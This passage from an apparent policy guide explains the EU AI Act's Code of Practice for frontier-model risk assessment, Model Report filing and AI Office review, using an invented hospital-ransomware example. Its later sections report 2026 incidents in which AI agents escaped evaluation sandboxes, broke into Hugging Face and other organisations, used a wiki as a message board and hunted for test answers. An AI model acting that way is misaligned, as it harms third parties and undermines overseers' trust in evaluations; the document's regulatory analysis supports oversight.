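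The invented tier also covers only part of an attack, from inside the network to encryption, so a model that was excellent at getting in or at negotiating ransoms could stay below the tier indefinitely. Tiers closer to harm are more clearly relevant but harder to measure. For example, METR's sample tier for chemical and biological weapons is much easier to justify than its tier of eight-hour cyber challenges, but much harder to measure.

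The Code allows a tier to include risk estimates as well as capabilities. The company could decide, for example, that a model reaches the tier if it finishes half of the runs or if the higher estimate of added damage exceeds a set amount. The decision would then take the experts' disagreement into account. The company would also have a reason to prefer experts who give low estimates, so it should pick the experts before it sees the test results.

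Alternatively, the company could keep the capability tier and estimate in advance how much harm it represents. It would ask the experts to estimate the criminals' success rate with a model that finished half of the runs. If they said 12%, the tier would correspond to about EUR 400 million in added damage a year. The company would then have to defend releasing a model just below the tier, which might add nearly as much damage. Many Frameworks would be clearer if they included that justification.

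### What "acceptable" means when signatories set the criteria

The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Each signatory chooses its criteria, applies them to its own model and decides whether the result is acceptable. Measure 4.1 limits this freedom by requiring the Framework to justify how the criteria ensure that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A company that picked a round number for its tier without considering harm would struggle to show that its criteria ensure this.

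There is a case for leaving the choice to signatories. Companies know their own models best, and a single legal limit on expected harm would depend on estimates that can differ by a factor of 200. Such a limit might also encourage companies to adjust their assumptions until their estimates fell below it.

The main argument against letting companies set their own limits on acceptable risk is that the company gains from the release while hospitals and patients bear the damage. Two companies with identical risk estimates could also reach opposite decisions while each follows its own Framework. A fixed limit would at least apply equally to both.

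The risk attributed to a model depends heavily on what the company compares it with. The baseline could be a world with no useful AI, as Murray and colleagues define it, or a world in which criminals already use a competitor's model. If a competitor's model already allowed 50 attacks a year with a 7% success rate, a new model of the same quality would add EUR 150 million in damage by the first comparison and nothing by the second. The second comparison fairly describes the effect of one release, but if every company used it, each could call its own contribution negligible while the total damage stayed EUR 150 million higher. Measure 3.1 mentions the capabilities of other models on the market as useful information, but the Code does not say which baseline to use, so a signatory should report the risk against both.

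A company might also want to weigh the damage against the model's benefits, such as helping hospitals find and fix their own security weaknesses. Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits. The risk estimate can include help for defenders if it reduces attackers' chance of success, but revenue or general usefulness would not reduce the risk.

The company must also judge overall systemic risk. It might tolerate EUR 150 million a year if hospital ransomware were the only scenario, but the same model could also help with fraud or attacks on power grids. Adding up the scenarios would still miss some of the risk. Murray and colleagues caution that their nine models do not give the total change in global cyber risk, because they had to narrow each scenario to estimate it accurately.

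### How large the safety margin should be

The safety margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for possible changes in the model or other sources of risk after the assessment, possible errors in the assessment, and possible failures of the safeguards.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network show how the first two can arise together. The model finished 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished 6 of 10 in May. If the invented tier had been based on AISI's simulated network, a company that only compared the scores with 50% would have put the April version below the tier and the May version above it.

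Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the newer one was better. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 7% to 65% for the April version and 26% to 88% for the May version. If the two were equally capable and completed nine of the 20 runs in total, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version. The results also do not show that the versions were equally capable, and a company would be unwise to assume they were.

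The company could build the margin into its reading of the tier by treating the tier as reached unless a model exactly at the tier would have less than, say, a 5% chance of a result as low as the one observed. A model with a 50% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 17% of the time, so the April result would fail this test. Two successes would also narrowly fail, at 5.5%, but one would pass, and the invented company's zero would pass easily.

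More runs reduce the effect of chance but not of weak elicitation. To allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after release, the company could act at a level below the tier, for instance when the model might finish a quarter of runs. The model's ten failures would then not quite be enough, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. If an eleventh run also failed, that limit would fall to 24%. The company should choose the lower level before testing, because afterwards it could easily settle on one that the results already met.

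The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company that expected its previous model to solve few cyber tasks, but saw users do much more with it, should widen its safety margin for the next one. It can do this only if it has kept its old estimates and compared them with what happened.

Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for safeguards by adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model. If the company's filters kept out half of the criminal groups, the added damage in the hospital scenario would fall, on the simplest assumption, to between EUR 75 million and EUR 200 million. They left this factor out of their own results because attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models. A company that includes it needs evidence from red-teaming, and should assume that once one group finds a way past the filters,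 the method will spread.

A company can also build a margin into the estimate itself, by basing the decision on 12% instead of 7%. The precautionary principle in Recital (g) supports this where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The report should show where the company has applied each margin, so that readers can tell whether it has allowed for the same uncertainty twice or not at all.

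### Deciding whether to proceed

Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release. A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. If its current model is just below a risk tier and the next checkpoint is likely to reach that tier, the signatory should prepare the safeguards before it continues development.

If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may have to withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. It must also repeat the assessment, even if it only adds a filter. The capability result would stay the same because a filter does not change what the underlying model can do, so the new justification would depend on how well the filter works.

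The hospital example has no obvious answer. The tier supports release, but the damage estimate supports it much less, and two steps of the scenario remain untested. The most defensible choice is probably to run the missing extortion test before deciding. If the company does not want to wait, it could release the model with its cyber abilities limited to vetted users, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard, and assess that restricted version. Releasing the model to everyone because it finished none of the ten runs would be hard to justify, since the company's own experts did not find that result decisive.

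### Writing the justification

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must then give a detailed justification for why the systemic risk is acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the safety margins, and an account of how the company made the decision.

The conditions are the easiest part to write badly. A useful condition names something the company could observe and links it to an assumption. "If the risk increases materially" is too broad because it doesn't specify what to look for. The entries below are invented examples.

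| Assumption in the justification | Condition under which it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Criminals succeed in about 7% of attacks | Six or more successful campaigns of this kind in a year |
| The model cannot finish the simulated attack in half of runs | A new checkpoint or better agent software finishes two or more of ten |
| The model adds little to extortion | Investigators find it in use in real ransom negotiations |
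| Filters keep out half of the groups | A working method of getting past them appears on a public forum |

The number in the first row can be checked against the estimates. The chance of six or more successes in a year is about 1% without the model, 14% if the 7% estimate is right and 56% if the 12% estimate is right. Six successes would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the lower estimate, though they would not disprove it. Five or fewer would not confirm it, because that would still happen 44% of the time if the 12% estimate is right. A signatory that waits for real attacks to correct its estimates may wait for years, so it also needs conditions that it can test itself. When one of the conditions occurs, the signatory has to revise the report.

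In its account of the decision, the company should state which estimate it relied on and why. Measure 7.2 also requires the company to describe whether and how input from external evaluators informed the decision. If an external evaluator argued for 12% and the company released the model on the basis of 7%, the AI Office should be able to learn this, and the company's reasons, from the report.

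## Filing, delaying and updating the report

After deciding to release a model, the signatory must submit the Model Report to the AI Office on time and keep it accurate while the model is on the market. Measure 7.7 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues sets the filing deadlines, and Measure 7.6 covers updates.

| What the signatory must do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Confirm its Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
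| Send the Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Send a delayed Model Report or update | Up to 15 business days late, if the signatory files an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
| Finish an update after a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Finish any other update | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it |
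| Send a finished update | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Update the report on any of its most capable models | At least every six months |

The glossary defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. A company whose risk committee meets once a quarter could therefore finish an update in January, approve it in March and still file it on time. The only limit on the wait is a "reasonable amount of time", which is not defined.

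Measure 7.7 does not require a signatory to wait for the AI Office's reaction, so it could release a new model on the same day it files the report.

A signatory can skip the six-monthly update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last version of the report.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
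- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The first exception is narrower than it looks, because giving an unchanged model access to a new tool changes its affordances. The second depends on the company's own launch plans, and the Code does not specify what happens if the launch is delayed. A cautious signatory would prepare the update even if it expected an exception to apply.

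An update contains revised versions of everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5, based on a new full assessment, plus a changelog.

### The interim report

The interim report needs to contain only the justification for release (Measure 7.2) and any material changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It can omit the model description, evaluation results and sample transcripts, risk modelling, description of the safeguards and external evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore receive the justification for release up to three weeks before the supporting evidence.

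In the invented hospital example, the interim report could state that the model had not reached the company's cyber tier and that the company's experts estimated the added damage at EUR 150 million to EUR 400 million a year. The transcripts of the ten failed attacks could arrive 15 business days later, when criminals could already have paid for access to the model.

The delay applies only to delivering the report. Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and Commitment 7 requires the signatory to create the report by then too. Read strictly, this means a company that uses the delay is holding back a complete report, which would be an odd choice. Perhaps the drafters expected companies to be polishing the text at launch. Either way, a company cannot use the 15 days to finish testing.

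Measure 7.2 calls for a "detailed" justification, so a good interim report would include the most important evidence. The AI Office can ask for the underlying evaluation records in the meantime. The Code does not specify how or when the AI Office decides whether a signatory is acting in good faith, so a company that plans to use the delay would be wise to ask before launch.

The delay also applies to updates, and it seems to run from the date the update would otherwise be due. If so, an update could reach the AI Office 20 business days after the company approved it, which is a long time if a serious incident prompted the update.

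### The short cut for similar models

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about it. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
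- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if the signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and no other known difference could materially increase the risk. The signatory may disregard small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

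The comparison applies to one risk at a time. If a new model is similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyber offence, the signatory still needs external evaluators for cyber offence. The signatory must file a Model Report in either case.

The status exempts the signatory from external evaluations before release, from giving external evaluators free access afterwards, and from the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The exemption from six-monthly updates expressly requires the model to be similarly safe for every identified risk, but the wording of the exemption from the public summary does not. A signatory could argue that similar safety on one risk is enough to avoid publishing a summary, but that reading would make little sense because the summary has to cover the risk assessment results in general.

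A more capable model can easily meet the benchmark condition by luck. Suppose the reference model's true success rate on a benchmark is 60% and the new model's is 65%. If each attempts 100 independent tasks, the new model will score no higher than the reference model about a quarter of the time. Running more tasks would make this less likely, but not if both models solve nearly all of them. Under Appendix 2, signatories are to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

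Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models scores three points higher than the one before, the fifth will score 12 points above the first, but no single increase will look material if the company compares each model only with its predecessor. Appendix 2 does not clearly rule this out. The simplest protection is to compare every new model with the last one that went through the complete assessment, including external evaluations.

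The reference model may never have had such an assessment, because models on the market before the Code's publication, such as OpenAI's o3, can qualify without a Model Report. Until the August 2027 deadline for older models, a company could justify a new model by comparing it with one whose risks were never documented for the AI Office.

The third condition covers only *known* differences. Two models with identical benchmark scores may differ in how readily they ignore instructions or try to get around restrictions. A company that has not tested for such differences can honestly report that it knows of none.

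If a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident casts doubt on its safety, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. The appendix does not require the signatory to withdraw the dependent models in the meantime, but the general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies.

### Smaller firms, joint reports and records

Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the next size up, may write shorter entries, but they must cover the same topics and meet the same deadlines. This allowance depends on the company's size, while Recital (c) ties the level of detail to the risk. A small company whose model is near a risk tier should therefore cut detail on other matters, such as the training method, before cutting detail on that risk.

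A joint report makes sense when a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and relies on the larger model's evaluations. It avoids repetition, but a serious incident involving the small model could then require an update to the report for both models.

Measure 10.1 requires the signatory to keep up-to-date records supporting the report. These describe the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems (as far as the signatory knows), its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The signatory must keep them for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market and give them to the AI Office on request.

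The signatory must also keep track of its reasons for choosing a state-of-the-art method when it relies on that choice to show compliance. In the hospital example, its records of key decisions would include the two experts' written reasons for their illustrative estimates of 7% and 12%. A company that kept only the final average would struggle to reconstruct those reasons years later.

The signatory is the first to judge whether a public summary is "necessary" under Measure 10.2. The update rules provide one argument for reading "necessary" broadly. An incident involving another company's similar model can require a signatory to update its own report, but the signatory can recognise a similar model only from public information and its own private knowledge. If no company published summaries, signatories would have trouble telling which incidents might require an update.

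### What happened in summer 2026

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for finding the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds. The incidents of summer 2026 are a good test of these examples because models reached external systems during their developers' evaluations.

In July, during an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model left their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached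 real organisations during cyber evaluations (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs (Hardwareluxx, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*).

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. More reports followed as outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had earlier used a German wiki as a message board and targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

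| Incident | What the Commission received | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Informal notice and a formal incident report | Notice before 21 July; formal report by 18 September at the latest |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Informal notice | Before 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Accounts conflict | By 7 September, if at all |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | No formal report, though the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI | Position on 18 September |

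The entries on the formal Hugging Face report and on RubyGems come from Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, which also states that OpenAI did not report the wiki case. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story, states that it did. The conflict may come from an ambiguous statement by the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier. In the fuller quotation in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), he confirms that OpenAI sent "an incident report" but does not specify which incident it covered. He was answering questions about the wiki, so the Reuters reading is natural, but he could have meant the Hugging Face report.

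Measure 9.3 requires an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the signatory learning that its model was involved. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest, so its report on the Hugging Face breach was due by 26 July if the breach counted as serious. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's was due by 4 August. The companies' early notice probably satisfied the Commission's immediate need to know, but an initial report must also cover the chain of events, the harm and the company's response.

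It is less clear that any deadline applied to the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences.

### Whether the incidents require an update

The update rules are broader than the incident rules because they also cover near misses. The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

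| Example in Measure 7.6 | Summer 2026 incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A condition that the signatory listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred | Depends on each company's confidential list |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially | Weak, because the incidents may have revealed existing behaviour |
| The model's use or integration into AI systems has changed or will change materially | Probably not |
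| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar model | Yes, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any of the Claude models on the EU market |
| Evaluations have lost external validity, better methods have appeared, or the assessment looks materially inaccurate for another reason | Probably, since OpenAI's models were looking for test answers, which casts doubt on their scores |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that the model is a released product available in Europe. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so the AI Office should already have a Model Report on it.

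OpenAI could argue that the incident does not automatically undermine its justification, because the unreleased model may have done most of the damage. If the released model played a minor part, OpenAI might reasonably conclude that its justification still held, but it would need to have investigated first and kept a record of its reasons. OpenAI could also argue that its customers do not use the model in the company's test environment, but this argument is weaker. The glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the company uses the model to develop or evaluate other models, so a justification that covered only customers would have been incomplete from the start.

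The incidents could also affect a third signatory that had none, if its model had materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. That signatory would have to consider whether its own justification still held. The powerful unreleased model would be less relevant here, because a much more capable model is not a "similar model" under the glossary.

The Code sets no fixed deadline for such updates. The Commission's statements to the press were about incident reports, and Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company filed one.

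### Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the incident outside the Act's reporting rules. But according to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official holds that the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market.

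Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes it easier to defend the claim that this incident was reportable, because the exemption for testing before release does not fit a model that is already on sale. If only the unreleased model had taken part, the company could have argued that it was testing before release and never intended to test in the real world. The Commission would then have to show that an accidental escape counts as real-world testing, or rely on the effect on the EU market.

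Signatories promised more than the Act requires. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and Recital (a) includes development before release in that lifecycle. However, the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could penalise a signatory for breaking this promise in a case that the Act exempts.

The question was still open in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) describes an AI Office investigation of both companies and a dispute among lawyers over the Act's reach. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for more, but had not found a breach.

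Even if the exemption covers the unreleased model today, it will stop applying once OpenAI puts that model on the market. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider serious incidents and near misses when they identify a model's risks, and Measure 3.4 requires the same when they estimate those risks. The July breach would therefore have to inform the assessment in the model's first Model Report. OpenAI will need good records of the breach by then. According to Recital (j), information about an incident can be lost or overwritten if a company starts collecting it only after the incident.

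## How the AI Office can check the chain

The AI Office receives a Model Report when the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the signatory sends an interim report first. By then the company has already acted on the decision the office is checking. The office cannot repeat every company's tests, and the Code does not prescribe a method for reading a report. But a reviewer can learn a lot from the report alone by following the argument forwards from each scenario and backwards from the decision, and then asking which result would have changed that decision.

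In the hospital example, suppose the company released its model to all paying customers and gave two reasons in its report. The first was that the model had not reached the cyber tier, since it finished none of ten simulated attacks. The second was that the model would add about EUR 150 million in damage a year, assuming that 7% of attacks succeed. All the figures in the example are invented.

### Forwards from the scenario

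For each step of the attack, the reviewer looks for a test, then for where the result enters the risk estimate, and then for its effect on the decision. The Code does not expressly tie each evaluation to a scenario, so the report may not present its evidence in this order, and the reviewer may have to assemble the table below from separate parts of the report.

| Step | Test (invented) | Role in the estimate and decision |
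| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | None | Affects the 7% only as an assumption |
| Entry | 30 of 50 vulnerability tasks solved | The experts disagreed about how much this would help criminals |
| Spread and encryption | 0 of 10 simulated attacks finished | Main support for the finding that the model had not reached the tier |
| Extortion | None | Affects the 7% only as an assumption |

The company tested only three of the attack's five steps, leaving out reconnaissance and extortion. The 7% estimate appears to cover all five because an expert who gives a success rate for the whole attack has to assume something about the untested steps. A reviewer who started from the list of evaluations would find each one relevant and could miss that two steps were untested.

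### Backwards from the decision

Working backwards, the reviewer starts from the finding that the risk is acceptable and asks what supports each claim, until the trail ends in something that somebody measured or observed. The claim about the tier ends in ten transcripts, which the reviewer can read. The claim about damage has more parts:

added damage = (50 attacks × 7% × EUR 100 million) − EUR 200 million = EUR 150 million

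The EUR 200 million is the yearly damage without the model, from 40 attacks with a 5% chance of success. The company might be able to support those numbers with incident records. The 50 attacks with the model are a forecast. The 7% chance of success comes from one expert's argument that groups like this already buy stolen passwords, so a model that finds software flaws adds little. None of the company's tests measured how often such a group would succeed.

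The other expert's 12% has no better support, so the reviewer would gain little by substituting it. It would be better to ask how many recent attacks on hospitals began with stolen passwords, because the company could answer that without testing the model.

This check also shows which results the company left out of its argument. If the justification omits the 30 solved vulnerability tasks, the reviewer has found a worrying result that the company has not explained.

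### The result that would reverse the decision

The reviewer then asks how much each result would have to change for the company's own criteria to rule out the release. To reach the tier, the model would have had to finish five of its ten runs, or only two if the company used the 5% safety margin described earlier.

For the damage, let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds. With 50 attacks a year and EUR 100 million in damage from each success, the added damage in millions of euros is:

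5,000*p* − 200

If the company had set a limit of EUR 250 million, the decision would reverse at *p* = 9%, only two percentage points above the estimate and well within the range over which the experts disagree. With a limit of EUR 500 million, neither expert's figure would reverse the decision, so their disagreement would matter much less. If the company has set no limit, the reviewer should ask how much damage the company would have refused to accept.

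The same method shows which missing test matters more. If the attack succeeds only when every step does, raising the overall rate from 7% to 9% takes an improvement of about 29% in any one step. Criminals who already complete reconnaissance nine times in ten would reach only about 7.8% overall even if the model made that step succeed every time. Extortion could leave much more room for improvement. If the first expert assumed that the model gave no help there, a role-play test showing that it made negotiations succeed 30% more often would be enough to reverse the decision.

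Changing one number at a time can miss a problem, however. The added damage would be EUR 220 million if the model attracted 60 attacks a year instead of 50, and EUR 200 million if it raised the success rate to 8%. Both figures are under the limit, but the two changes together would add EUR 280 million in damage, which is over it. A more capable model could plausibly cause both, so the reviewer should also test combinations.

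### What five random samples reveal

The reviewer can check the test results against the transcripts. A signatory must supply at least five randomly sampled transcripts for each relevant evaluation. Some transcripts may have a flaw that makes the score unreliable. For example, the model might have run out of computing time, or the scoring software might have counted a refusal as a lack of ability. If the flaw affects a share *f* of a large set of transcripts, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one flawed transcript is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

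| Share of transcripts with the flaw | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five samples will almost certainly reveal a flaw that affects half the transcripts, but will usually miss one that affects a tenth. Even if all five are clean, a flaw could still affect as many as 45% of transcripts, at the 95% confidence level. If the reviewer recognises the flaw in only seven out of ten affected transcripts, the chance of finding the rarer flaw falls from 41% to 30%.

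Small tests are easier to check. The invented company ran only ten simulated attacks, so five samples cover half of them, and the AI Office can ask for the other five. If five of the 50 vulnerability task transcripts were faulty, a random sample of 22 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Samples are also more useful when combined across evaluations. If the company used the same agent software in ten evaluations and the software cut short a tenth of the runs in each, the 50 samples, five from each evaluation, would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one affected run.

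The company draws the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random. It could avoid this by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and choosing the numbers itself. The Code allows the office to ask for more samples, but with ten evaluations for each of the four specified risks, 29 samples per evaluation would come to 1,160 transcripts. At half an hour each, reading them would take more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one model. It makes more sense to start with the evaluations that could reverse the release decision.

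### The powers behind the questions

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Office can also use the powers that the Act gives the Commission. Cornelißen (2026) summarises the four main ones in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Possible use in the hospital example (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain both experts' written reasons and all ten transcripts |
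| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Run the missing extortion test and 20 more simulated attacks |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Limit the model's cyber abilities to vetted users |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise a misleading account of how it arrived at 7% |

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A question about the 7% would easily qualify, because the company's case for the release depends on that figure.

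Article 92 allows the Commission to check results without relying on the provider's account of them. If the AI Office ran 20 more simulated attacks and all of them failed, the upper limit on the model's true success rate would fall from about 26% to 9.5%. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and determine how the model behaves), its source code, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, because a company that could see the test questions might train its next model on them, which would make the test useless.

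Before the Commission orders measures under Article 93, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, according to Cornelißen. The provider can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. That partly makes up for the AI Office receiving the report so late. However, the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and a missing extortion test might not be enough.

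Fines can reach EUR 15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion would risk up to EUR 300 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. An information request about that conduct restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

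Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The same duty covers the independent experts the Commission appoints, and the Commission must check their security arrangements first.

### Who does the checking

Checking the chain takes people who can recognise a weak test. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office in the summer of 2026 to monitor AI companies. The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can ask the Commission to send an information request, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. One member is Yoshua Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's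 *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. He co-chaired the work on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the panel has some first-hand knowledge of what the drafters meant.

The Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports the office's work on testing and evaluating models. He researches the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

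The office also buys in help, and one lot of its call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. By 10 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

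Evaluators who are both skilled and independent may be hard to find. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably sensible, since many of the people with the best tests, including SecureBio, have worked with the developers.

### The first information requests

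The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the letters in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions on safety, and more than 30 companies received questions on copyright. The safety questions covered:

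- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model;
- how much access external evaluators have, and what companies do with outside safety recommendations;
- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

Sources disagree on the date of the AI Office's first information requests. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The evidence favours Mätzler's date. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the letters had gone out. The Commission confirmed them to the press on 1 September.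 The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen made on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which is mentioned in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story.

It is also unclear how binding the letters were, but answering them was probably not optional. Mätzler quotes their title as "Simple request for information". In some EU procedures, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq describes this distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, does not make the distinction and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. The title therefore probably marked the letters as a first step. This fits Euractiv's account, in which a company that does not reply gets a second request before a fine.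 Hardwareluxx reported in October that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public.

The Commission did not at first name the companies that had received its safety questions. In August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. By November, Virkkunen was describing the August request as one to all the main AI companies.

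On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. By 9 November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. In October, Punto Informatico had called the Commission's inquiries an investigation, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could open later.

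The topics she listed in August are about how companies work, not about the reasoning in a particular Model Report. The AI Office already has the signatories' reports, so it may not have needed to ask for them. The November questions relate more directly to the chain. If a company had to change its practices after an incident, the AI Office can compare the change with the assumptions in the company's report and check whether the justification for release still holds.

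### GovAI's study of biological risk

GovAI is a non-profit that researches AI policy. Its paper *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (19 October 2026) finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. It identifies three problems for oversight.

One is that providers' evaluations are hard to compare, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Suppose two models each answer a typical question correctly 30% of the time. A company that counts a question as solved if any of five independent attempts succeeds would report 83%, and a company that allows one attempt would report 30%. Both figures would be correct, but a reviewer who saw only the scores would think the models were very different.

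GovAI also found that companies have mostly evaluated models for ordinary public release, and less consistently for other situations, such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users access to abilities withheld from the public. In the hospital example, the company might limit the model's cyber abilities to vetted users. The main risk would then be that criminals obtained a vetted account, and the AI Office could learn little about that risk from tests of the public version. The reviewer should therefore follow the chain separately for each version of the model.

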